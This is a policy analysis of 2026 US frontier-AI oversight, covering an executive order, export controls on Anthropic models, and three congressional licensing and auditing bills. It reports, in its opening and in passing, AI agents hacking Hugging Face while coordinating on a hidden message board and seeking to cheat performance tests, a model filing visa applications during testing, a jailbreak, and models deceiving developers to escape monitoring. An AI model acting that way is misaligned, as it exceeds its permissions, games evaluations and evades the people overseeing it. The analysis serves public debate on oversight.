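LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the bill after it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill's sponsors began to press for it again after an incident that OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026. OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had coordinated on their own message board while looking for security flaws and ways to cheat on performance tests.

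In September Blumenthal wrote to Altman about the breach. His letter, which his office published in *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, cites reporting that OpenAI had dictated the terms of an outside audit and limited it to one week of data. Researchers later found that the agents had been communicating for weeks on an abandoned German website, in nearly 20,000 posts. Blumenthal argued that this showed the need for "vigorous, mandatory independent auditing", such as S.2938 would require.

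The incident is a good argument for section 4(a) of the bill, which would have let the Energy Secretary demand OpenAI's records without negotiating over their scope. The bar on release would have helped less, because agents can break into another company's systems while their developer is still testing them. Blumenthal overstated the auditing provision, since the bill calls for independent assessments only where feasible.

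He and Hawley then asked congressional leaders for a vote, Solender (2026) reported on September 15 in the Axios article *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. They wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about whether such agents could damage the country's computer systems. They argued that Congress could not wait much longer to legislate on frontier AI and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". About a week earlier, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly voiced fears about their own products, which had revived several other AI bills as well. But House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections.

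On September 30, Hawley held a hearing on rogue AI agents, where he called for new AI regulation and promoted a forthcoming bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by their agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

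## The executive branch's review of model releases in 2026

While the bills from Romney, Hawley and Blumenthal made no progress, the executive branch began reviewing models on its own authority. Anthropic prompted the reviews in April 2026 when it announced that a preview of its model Claude Mythos had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in the major operating systems and web browsers. Tom's Hardware reports that officials then briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned executive order, and that an early, unsigned draft would have made pre-release vetting mandatory.

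President Trump had first taken the opposite position, rescinding Biden's AI order on his first day in office. By May 2026, the leading companies were cooperating with a new White House effort, partly to avoid "more draconian steps", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology announced that a task force from several agencies would test models before release.

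Trump then canceled a signing event planned for May 21 because he disliked the order's text. He told reporters that he didn't want anything to get in the way of the US lead over China, Fortune (2026) reported. Officials cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30 before he signed the order on June 2, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

### Executive Order 14409

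The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that much of the order concerns defending computer systems against attackers who use AI. Section 3 covers the release of models. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

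Section 3(b) gave the agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The company and officials would choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so everyone else could wait considerably longer than 30 days.

Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any authority to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. But the disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5(a) preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The order therefore created no license requirement, but it did not prevent a department from imposing one under an existing statute.

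The order provides for no public comment on the threshold or the framework, and under section 5(c) it creates no enforceable rights for anyone. The order also omits the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. A department spokesperson declined to answer questions from Axios about the omission.

The framework doesn't cover risks from pathogens, because its threshold depends on cyber capabilities alone. This fits Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026), which describes a policy aimed more at cybersecurity and national security than at AI safety in general.

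### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

Ten days later, on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The letter required the company to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

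According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration, which turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Before the launch, the US government, a British government institute and others had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Anthropic said that if recalling models over such a narrow jailbreak became the general standard, nearly all frontier releases would halt.

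Press accounts of the letter differ in emphasis. Bloomberg, in a report carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), reported that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters, cited in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026), reported that Lutnick had pointed to possible use by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. Both accounts can be right, because Lutnick could have named a danger without giving evidence of it.

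According to the administration's account in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaking and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. Amazon invests in Anthropic and also builds its own models. If this account is correct, a company with commercial interests in the outcome got officials to act by contacting them privately, while other outsiders had no formal way to object. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks.

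In a second letter, on June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to organizations listed in an annex. He reserved the right to change the list at any time and left the controls on Fable 5 in place. A third letter, dated June 30, lifted the controls on both models after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

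### The legal basis for the controls

The June 12 letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and regulations under it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Section 4817(a), in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, requires the President to run a process for identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security.
2. Section 4817(b)(1) requires the Commerce Secretary to control exports of the technologies identified. The Secretary may use interim controls, including simply informing a person that an export needs a license. Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter.
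3. A separate regulation, 15 CFR 744.22(b), lets the Bureau require a license where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.
4. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export". The requirement could therefore reach people in Anthropic's own offices.

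The Commerce Department keeps such letters private. It has often sent them to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies several weak points in the Department's letter. The Department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had taken the opposite view of software that customers use over the internet. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Department control remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think it cannot do so already.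 The regulation on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person.

Under section 4817(a)(2)(C), the process for identifying emerging technologies must "include a notice and comment period" for the public, and section 4817(b)(1) allows controls only on technologies identified through that process. If nobody had put frontier models through it, that is another reason to doubt the Department's first legal ground, although its second doesn't depend on the process.

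In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the Department had followed the statute's public notice process and, if not, what allowed it to skip the process. They also asked whether it would make a general rule through notice and comment. The statute does require public notice, though the letter cites the wrong paragraph for it.

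### What the exemption in section 4821 removes

The export control statute exempts these actions from ordinary rulemaking and most court review. Under section 4821(a) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, functions exercised under the statute are not subject to sections 551, 553 through 559, or 701 through 706 of title 5, which include the notice and comment requirement and the usual right to sue an agency. The statute makes two exceptions, one of which entitles a company to a formal hearing before the Department fines it.

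The exemption also removes the modest protections that sections 555 and 558 give to outsiders who write to an agency and to companies that hold its licenses. The public therefore has a smaller role here than it would under a licensing bill that didn't mention procedure.

But section 4821 sets aside only the general Act. The comment period in section 4817 is part of the export statute, so the exemption does not cancel it. It is unclear how anyone could enforce the comment period, because the normal lawsuit over a skipped one relies on the sections that Congress set aside.

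The previous export statute contained a similar exemption, and the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) described licensing decisions under that statute as "final and unreviewable". But the statute's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* section also stated Congress's intent that the public have a meaningful opportunity to comment on new export regulations where practicable, a clause that Section 4821 lacks.

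Courts can still hear constitutional claims and, in rare cases, claims that an agency acted entirely outside its powers. The Supreme Court called the second kind "essentially a Hail Mary pass" in the 2025 nuclear waste case. Legion LegalTech, a software company with employees in Canada that had built its product on Fable 5, brought such a claim on June 23. It argued that the controls exceeded the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Department lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court little to decide.

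Legion at least had a concrete injury, because it lost a product it depended on. A person who thinks the Department lifted the controls too early has usually not suffered an injury yet, so they would probably lack standing even without section 4821.

### OpenAI's preview and the unpublished framework

OpenAI never received a public order like Anthropic's. On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The company said the government had requested the limited release. Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

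The delay lasted less than two weeks, but OpenAI said publicly, and may have told the government directly, that such reviews were not sustainable, Axios reported. A request is even harder to challenge in court than an export control letter, because the Administrative Procedure Act normally allows suits only over final agency action with legal consequences, and OpenAI was formally free to refuse.

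In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed three open questions: the review process, the definition of a frontier model, and whether the framework was truly voluntary. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The text was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had been given a copy, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

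### The SI Force

On September 29 the White House announced a "super intelligence" executive order and an accord with AI companies. The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Days later Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force (CBS News, 2026, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it.

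The Force took its first "action" before it had adopted a charter. A State Department spokesman said it was responding to an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). In October the Force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

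The Force adopted the charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle advanced AI. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Force had commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The study will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. Because the Council is an advisory committee, the study may give outsiders a chance to be heard on general policy, but not on any particular release.

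On December 3 the Force met the six companies in the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They agreed on dates for commitments that previously had none. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

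The listed commitments create an audit scheme rather than a licensing scheme, because they don't let an auditor block a model. They also don't require anyone to publish the auditor's findings. The companies will hire the auditors themselves, so Blumenthal's September complaint about OpenAI's outside audit applies here too.

### The nine questions

The export controls and the voluntary framework need separate answers, because only the controls had legal force.

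| Question | Export controls of June 2026 | Framework under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What needs permission? | Access by any foreign national to two named models | Nothing on paper; in practice, OpenAI delayed a broad release at the government's request |
| 2. Who decides, and does that body promote the industry? | The Commerce Secretary, whose department also promotes American business | The NSA Director decides which models are covered; the order names nobody to clear a release |
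| 3. Can the public comment on general rules? | Not under the general Act; section 4817 has its own comment period for identifying technologies | No provision, and the text is secret |
| 4. Must the agency announce each case? | No | No |
| 5. Is there a public or an applicant's hearing? | Neither, except a company's hearing before a fine | Neither |
| 6. Can outsiders intervene? | No | No |
| 7. Does the file become public? | No | No; the benchmarks are classified and nondisclosure rules protect the models |
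| 8. Do outside advisers review decisions? | Not on particular letters; a technology advisory committee is exempt from open-meeting rules | No provision; the order has agencies consult one another |
| 9. Who may sue? | Mainly people harmed by a restriction, on narrow grounds | The order gives nobody enforceable rights |

Most of what the public knows about the June letters comes from Anthropic's statements and from copies that reached journalists. Section 4820(h) of the export statute also keeps license applications and related information confidential unless the Secretary finds that disclosure is in the national interest.

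Congress can learn more, but it mostly has to ask. The chair or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction may request information obtained under the statute. The Department must also report on its controls on emerging technologies every 180 days, but the June controls lasted only a tenth of that time. Two committees get advance notice of changes to the export regulations, but a letter to one company doesn't change the regulations, so it requires no notice. None of these duties cover the voluntary framework, and several senators had to write to the administration to ask about it.

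Rival developers know that Anthropic lost 18 days of sales because of a jailbreak, but they don't know which capabilities or failures would lead to the same result for them. The House members asked whether the Department had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Companies in the December meeting could ask officials such questions directly, which gave them an advantage over smaller developers outside the accord.

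### The charge of secret licensing

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government now runs a de facto licensing system, in which companies cannot safely refuse officially voluntary reviews. He says officials set the standards for new models, help decide who gets them early and determine when the public may have them, all without explicit authority from Congress. He argues that the export controls on Anthropic showed every other developer what might follow a refusal, though he doesn't claim that any single step amounts to licensing.

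Kessler's testimony supports him. Asked how the government could get the next company to come forward, Kessler said companies now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's voluntary path. By naming a penalty for declining, Kessler came close to conceding that the path isn't voluntary.

Conner's claim that the export controls starkly contradict the June order is less convincing. The controls contradict the order's spirit, but the order's disclaimer did not cover the export statute. The public evidence of coercion also comes from only two companies, and OpenAI got its broad release fairly quickly. But secrecy limits what anyone can conclude from this, since outsiders might never have found out if a company had dropped a model or accepted conditions on its behavior.

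He worries most about political abuse. He suggests that the administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the President's family had invested. He offers no evidence that either has happened.

The concern is still reasonable, given the administration's record with Anthropic. In February the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk during a dispute over military use of its models. On August 27 federal judge Rita Lin ruled the label unlawful and wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic won partly under the Administrative Procedure Act, but section 4821 would have barred the same claim against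 the export controls.

Conner accepts that a President may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to provide a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. His remedies rely on Congress and judges, and he doesn't propose that the public comment on a release or intervene in a review. Like Conner, Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, through a transparent statutory process. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would in effect put the current approach into law.

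### The administration's reasons, and the case for confidentiality

The administration presents the reviews as cooperation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the June order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. Kessler told the House committee that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, and he credited CAISI with that work.

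Kessler also defended the lack of formal process. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but he said an is-informed letter doesn't need their approval. So the decision to restrict Anthropic's models received less review within the government than an application to export them would have. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the Department was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. When Keith Self, a Texas Republican, questioned the Bureau's policies, Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

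There are good security reasons to keep parts of a review secret. If officials published a working jailbreak, others could use it before the company fixed it. A list of the flaws that Mythos found would help attackers until software makers patched those flaws, so the June order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to pass them. A foreign government could use the questions to learn what American agencies can detect. Companies would also be reluctant to hand over unreleased models without protection against leaks. An urgent threat may leave no time for a comment period.

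These reasons for secrecy apply to evidence and tests, and many no longer apply once someone has fixed the flaw. They don't justify keeping secret the framework's definition of a covered model, its deadlines or the identity of the official who clears a release. In export control, the Commerce Department normally publishes the list of goods that need a license and keeps individual applications confidential. Mayer Brown suggests a similar step for AI, in which the Bureau would publish technical thresholds under a temporary category for newly controlled items. A developer could build a model that falls just below a public threshold, but the sponsors of the 2024 and 2025 Senate bills accepted that risk when they wrote a threshold of 10^26 operations into their texts.

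## The congressional bills of 2026

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three main bills on frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of the most advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Hashim and colleagues. None had become law, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

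The bills differ over who examines a model and whether the developer must wait for approval before releasing it. The MONITOR Act would prohibit developers from releasing a model without approval. The FRONTIER Act would rely on private auditors and let developers release a model unless the government intervened. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies.

### The Great American AI Act draft

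The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much larger bill. On June 4, two days after Trump signed his order on voluntary reviews, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft. Two more members from each party joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft would have established CAISI in statute, with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. CAISI would have written voluntary standards. The draft would have required large developers to plan for the risks of new models before releasing them, and to report serious incidents. It would have overridden state laws on model development for three years.

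Section 102 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) provides for CAISI's director to meet twice a year with other agencies, companies and "other stakeholders as the Director deems appropriate". They would exchange advice on evaluating AI and try to speed up national standards. The meetings would not concern the release of any particular model.

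The sponsors changed several definitions between June and July. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* had identified three differences between the draft and existing state laws on frontier AI. The draft exempted all developers with revenue of $50 million or less, did not require a catastrophe to arise from a single incident, and defined a "critical safety incident" differently. The changes brought the draft closer to the state laws on all three points. The sponsors may have had other reasons, but the changes closely match the published criticism.

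The new definition of an incident benefits the public by covering a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which the June draft did not mention. Its drawback is that it drops the June draft's provision counting any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures. The July text instead requires actual harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, dangerous deception, or tampering with or theft of the model's weights. If a safeguard failed but nobody was hurt, the developer might not have to report it as an incident.

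### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on an online forum, describes the bill as the core of the June draft without the sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The post calls it "a visibility bill at heart", though with a strong enforcement power added.

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), deals only with catastrophic risk. Section 2(6) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped with a weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evaded control. The definition does not cover harm to jobs or civil liberties, which S.2938 would have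 the Energy Department study.

Section 2(6) of the FRONTIER Act excludes information that is already public in similar form, but only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model. This avoids the rising baseline in Romney's bill, because a developer could not excuse dangerous answers by showing that an older chatbot also gave them.

The July text applies to models whose training used more than 10^26 operations. A developer's duties increase with its size, measured by revenue and spending over the previous 36 months.

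| Developer | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any size | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
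| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also undergo assessment by a government-licensed auditor |

A company must meet both conditions to count as large or very large. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on a powerful model but sold almost nothing would therefore be exempt from the safety framework, the annual audit and the assessment. This is a serious gap, because a laboratory that keeps its best model for its own use may have little revenue.

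The agency could not close the gap, because section 3(f) allows it only to raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. The same section requires the agency to consider advances in algorithms, which are a reason to lower the computing threshold, but only Congress could lower it.

The report on each new model would describe the model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A developer could publish the report on the day of release and leave out trade secrets and security-sensitive details. The report would help users and researchers, but it would usually come too late for anyone who wanted to stop the release.

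Developers could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and enforce the penalties alongside the US attorney general. A person who spotted a false statement in a company's report could then take it to a state official instead of relying only on the federal regulator.

### A license for the auditor

The FRONTIER Act would require licenses for the private auditors that check developers' safety practices, but not for AI models. The bill calls these auditors "independent verification organizations." An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license them under rules that section 3(c) requires within 180 days of enactment.

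An auditor applying for a license would have to submit a plan that describes its tests, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors, and how it would get a developer to correct problems. Before granting the license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the auditor is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to "ensure" that the models it assesses reach an acceptable level of risk mitigation. The second condition is very demanding, because an auditor today could not honestly guarantee that its methods would find every danger. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that the science of testing was in its infancy.

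Under section 4(c), large developers would have to hire an outside auditor to check whether they followed their own safety frameworks. A company with a weak framework could pass that audit every year by following the framework. Very large developers would also need a licensed auditor to assess whether the framework was good enough.

The standard for that assessment, set in section 2(1), is that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and large each is. Marcus proposed much the same test in 2023, when he compared AI releases to drug approvals. The FDA, which approves drugs, is a public agency, but under the FRONTIER Act a private firm would first decide how many expected cures or how much economic growth would justify a small chance of mass death.

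Section 3(c)(2)(D) requires procedures for forming expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, which would advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking auditors' licenses. If the panels included people from outside the government, the Federal Advisory Committee Act would normally require open meetings, with exceptions for classified information and trade secrets. The public might therefore hear experts discuss whether an auditor is competent to test for biological risks, though it would not hear them discuss whether a new model is safe to release.

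### Emergency orders and the November revision

The July text defines an "imminent catastrophic risk", the kind of danger an emergency power would address, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". "Present or impending" describes the risk, not the harm. A catastrophic risk is any foreseeable and material chance of disaster, so a model can pose a present risk even if the disaster is years away. Read literally, the definition would allow emergency action against almost any model that counts as dangerous under the bill. A court might read it more narrowly, but Congress could avoid the problem by requiring that the harm be likely to occur soon.

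Trahan revised the bill in November and proposed an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place. It lets the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards, Hashim and colleagues report. The lack of standards makes the blocking power hard to predict, because a developer could follow its published framework, satisfy its auditor and still receive an order to stop.

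The bill has lost its Republican leader, Obernolte, for now. He was still talking with Trahan in early December but had not formally joined the revised version. The original had not advanced quickly. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who had joined in releasing the June draft, wanted a September markup, the session at which a committee amends and votes on a bill. He also wanted to add language on containing AI systems after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

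Containment needs separate language because section 2(8) defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, which excludes internal use and testing. The bill's requirements for safety frameworks and risk reports do cover internal use, but a check at deployment would have come too late to stop the OpenAI agents.

### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to his press release, carried by Targeted News Service. This account of the bill is based on a summary by Hashim and colleagues, who describe it as "a full-on licensing regime" in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill would have independent verification organizations do the testing.

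Schiff's proposal is the closest successor to what Altman and Amodei requested in 2023, which was that models pass safety tests before release. Approval would depend on the model, whereas a license under the Blumenthal–Hawley framework would depend on the company's safety programs. Schiff puts the regulator in the Commerce Department, but Altman, Blumenthal and Hawley wanted a separate body.

In September, Schiff wrote that Congress could not leave AI companies to regulate themselves as it had social media companies. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and said legislation should require them. Monitors report what they find but do not necessarily have the power to stop a release. By December, he had also proposed a power to stop releases.

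Under the MONITOR Act's approval requirement, a staff shortage at the agency would delay models instead of letting them through unexamined. An OpenAI blueprint for federal oversight would require CAISI to evaluate a model before release, but CAISI could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that this requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. The MONITOR Act's approach is safer, but it would put the agency under heavy pressure to approve models quickly, and companies with good political connections might get attention first.

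The bill could also give the public more opportunity to participate than the current release reviews do. Unless the bill contains an exemption like the one in the export control statute, the Administrative Procedure Act's defaults would apply, including public comment on general rules. Those defaults would not entitle an outsider to advance notice of an application or a hearing on it.

### The SAFE AI Act

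Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats from California and Virginia, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. They released a discussion draft about two weeks later. The act was the only one of the three bills with formal support from both parties in early December, though Maloy was its sole Republican sponsor.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment, according to Hashim and colleagues. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues use the term "licensing" only for the MONITOR Act, but the SAFE AI Act would also amount to licensing if developers had to wait for an official to confirm that a model meets the standards.

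Testing before internal use is the bill's clearest advantage over a rule that applies only to releases. Even when only employees have access to a model, it can help design its successor, search for security flaws or escape its test environment. The evaluators would also see the model much earlier than an outside reviewer who receives it shortly before launch, and could ask staff about problems that don't appear in written reports.

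Working inside the company carries its own risk of capture, because an evaluator who spends every day with the company's engineers may begin to share their view of what is normal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and it rotates them among sites to protect their independence. An AI agency would find rotation harder, since only a few companies develop frontier models and each uses different internal tools that take time to learn.

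The bill would also let CAISI require developers to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without human direction. No earlier proposal for a federal licensing agency had dealt with this so directly.

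If an agency licenses models one at a time, it might find each of five successive models acceptable compared with the one before it, even though the fifth is far more capable than anyone had prepared for. A limit on growth addresses the total change. Limits on inputs, such as computing power, would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, but better algorithms could still let capabilities grow quickly.

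Most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months, though the Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem, given the speed of AI progress. Some delay is hard to avoid if the agency must hire evaluators, write standards and answer public comments on them. But during those 18 months, the government's main power under the bill would be to stop particular models before it had published general standards. This would resemble the June letters to Anthropic, but with authority from Congress.

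The sponsors promise civil penalties, incident reporting, more transparency and due process, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs describes the emergency authority as "targeted" at models that pose a serious and immediate danger. If the final text keeps to that description, the authority will be narrower than the FRONTIER Act's definition of an imminent risk would allow. The bill would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. If a runaway agent damaged someone's computers, that person could use this provision.

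### Other plans in the Senate

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate Senate bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would give developers a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has proposed a Department of Artificial Intelligence, which would have to take public comment on its general rules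 unless its statute waived the requirement. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington has offered principles for legislation, which create no such duty until Congress turns them into law.

### When private auditors examine the model

The Administrative Procedure Act applies to government agencies. When an agency decides whether to approve a product, it compiles a file. In a public proceeding, this file is a docket that anyone can read and add to. The agency can also be sued if its reasoning is arbitrary. These rules ordinarily don't apply to a private auditor, even one with a government license.

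The virologist from the earlier example could write to the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary about a model that she suspects gives dangerous help with pathogens. But the auditor would have the test results, and could ignore a letter from her. She could not get the auditor's notes through the Freedom of Information Act, because that law covers only agency records. The Supreme Court held in *Forsham v. Harris* (1980) that research data held by a private organization are not agency records merely because the government funded the research.

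Once the auditor submitted its report to the Under Secretary, a member of the public could request it from the agency. The agency could withhold trade secrets, and section 3(c)(5) requires rules to protect them. Section 3(e)(2) mentions redactions under both the auditing and transparency sections, which suggests that the sponsors intended some version of the findings to become public, though that version would almost certainly omit the details of a dangerous biology test.

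Her best opportunities to participate would be in the auditing system. She could comment on the minimum requirements for assessments and argue that they should include testing whether a model helps with pathogens. She could also examine the model as an auditor's subcontractor, but she would then probably have to keep her findings confidential, as she would as an independent assessor under S.2938.

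If an auditor approved a model and the virologist later proved that it was dangerous, she could ask the Under Secretary to revoke the auditor's license. Section 3(c)(2)(C) requires revocation when models that an auditor has verified fail to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. The auditor can keep its license if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception gives auditors a good reason to report problems candidly. Revoking the license would not take the model off the market, though. The auditor would also have the usual protections for license holders under section 558 of the Administrative Procedure Act, while the virologist would have no formal role in the case.

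Private auditing has practical advantages. Auditors can pay higher salaries than the government and change their tests without a new regulation. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would lose their licenses if their methods became obsolete. Competition might encourage better tests, but it might also encourage leniency, because only a handful of companies would meet the "very large" threshold and losing one client could ruin a small auditor. Section 3(c)(1) requires auditors to report their sources of funding, which would make that dependence visible but would not end it.

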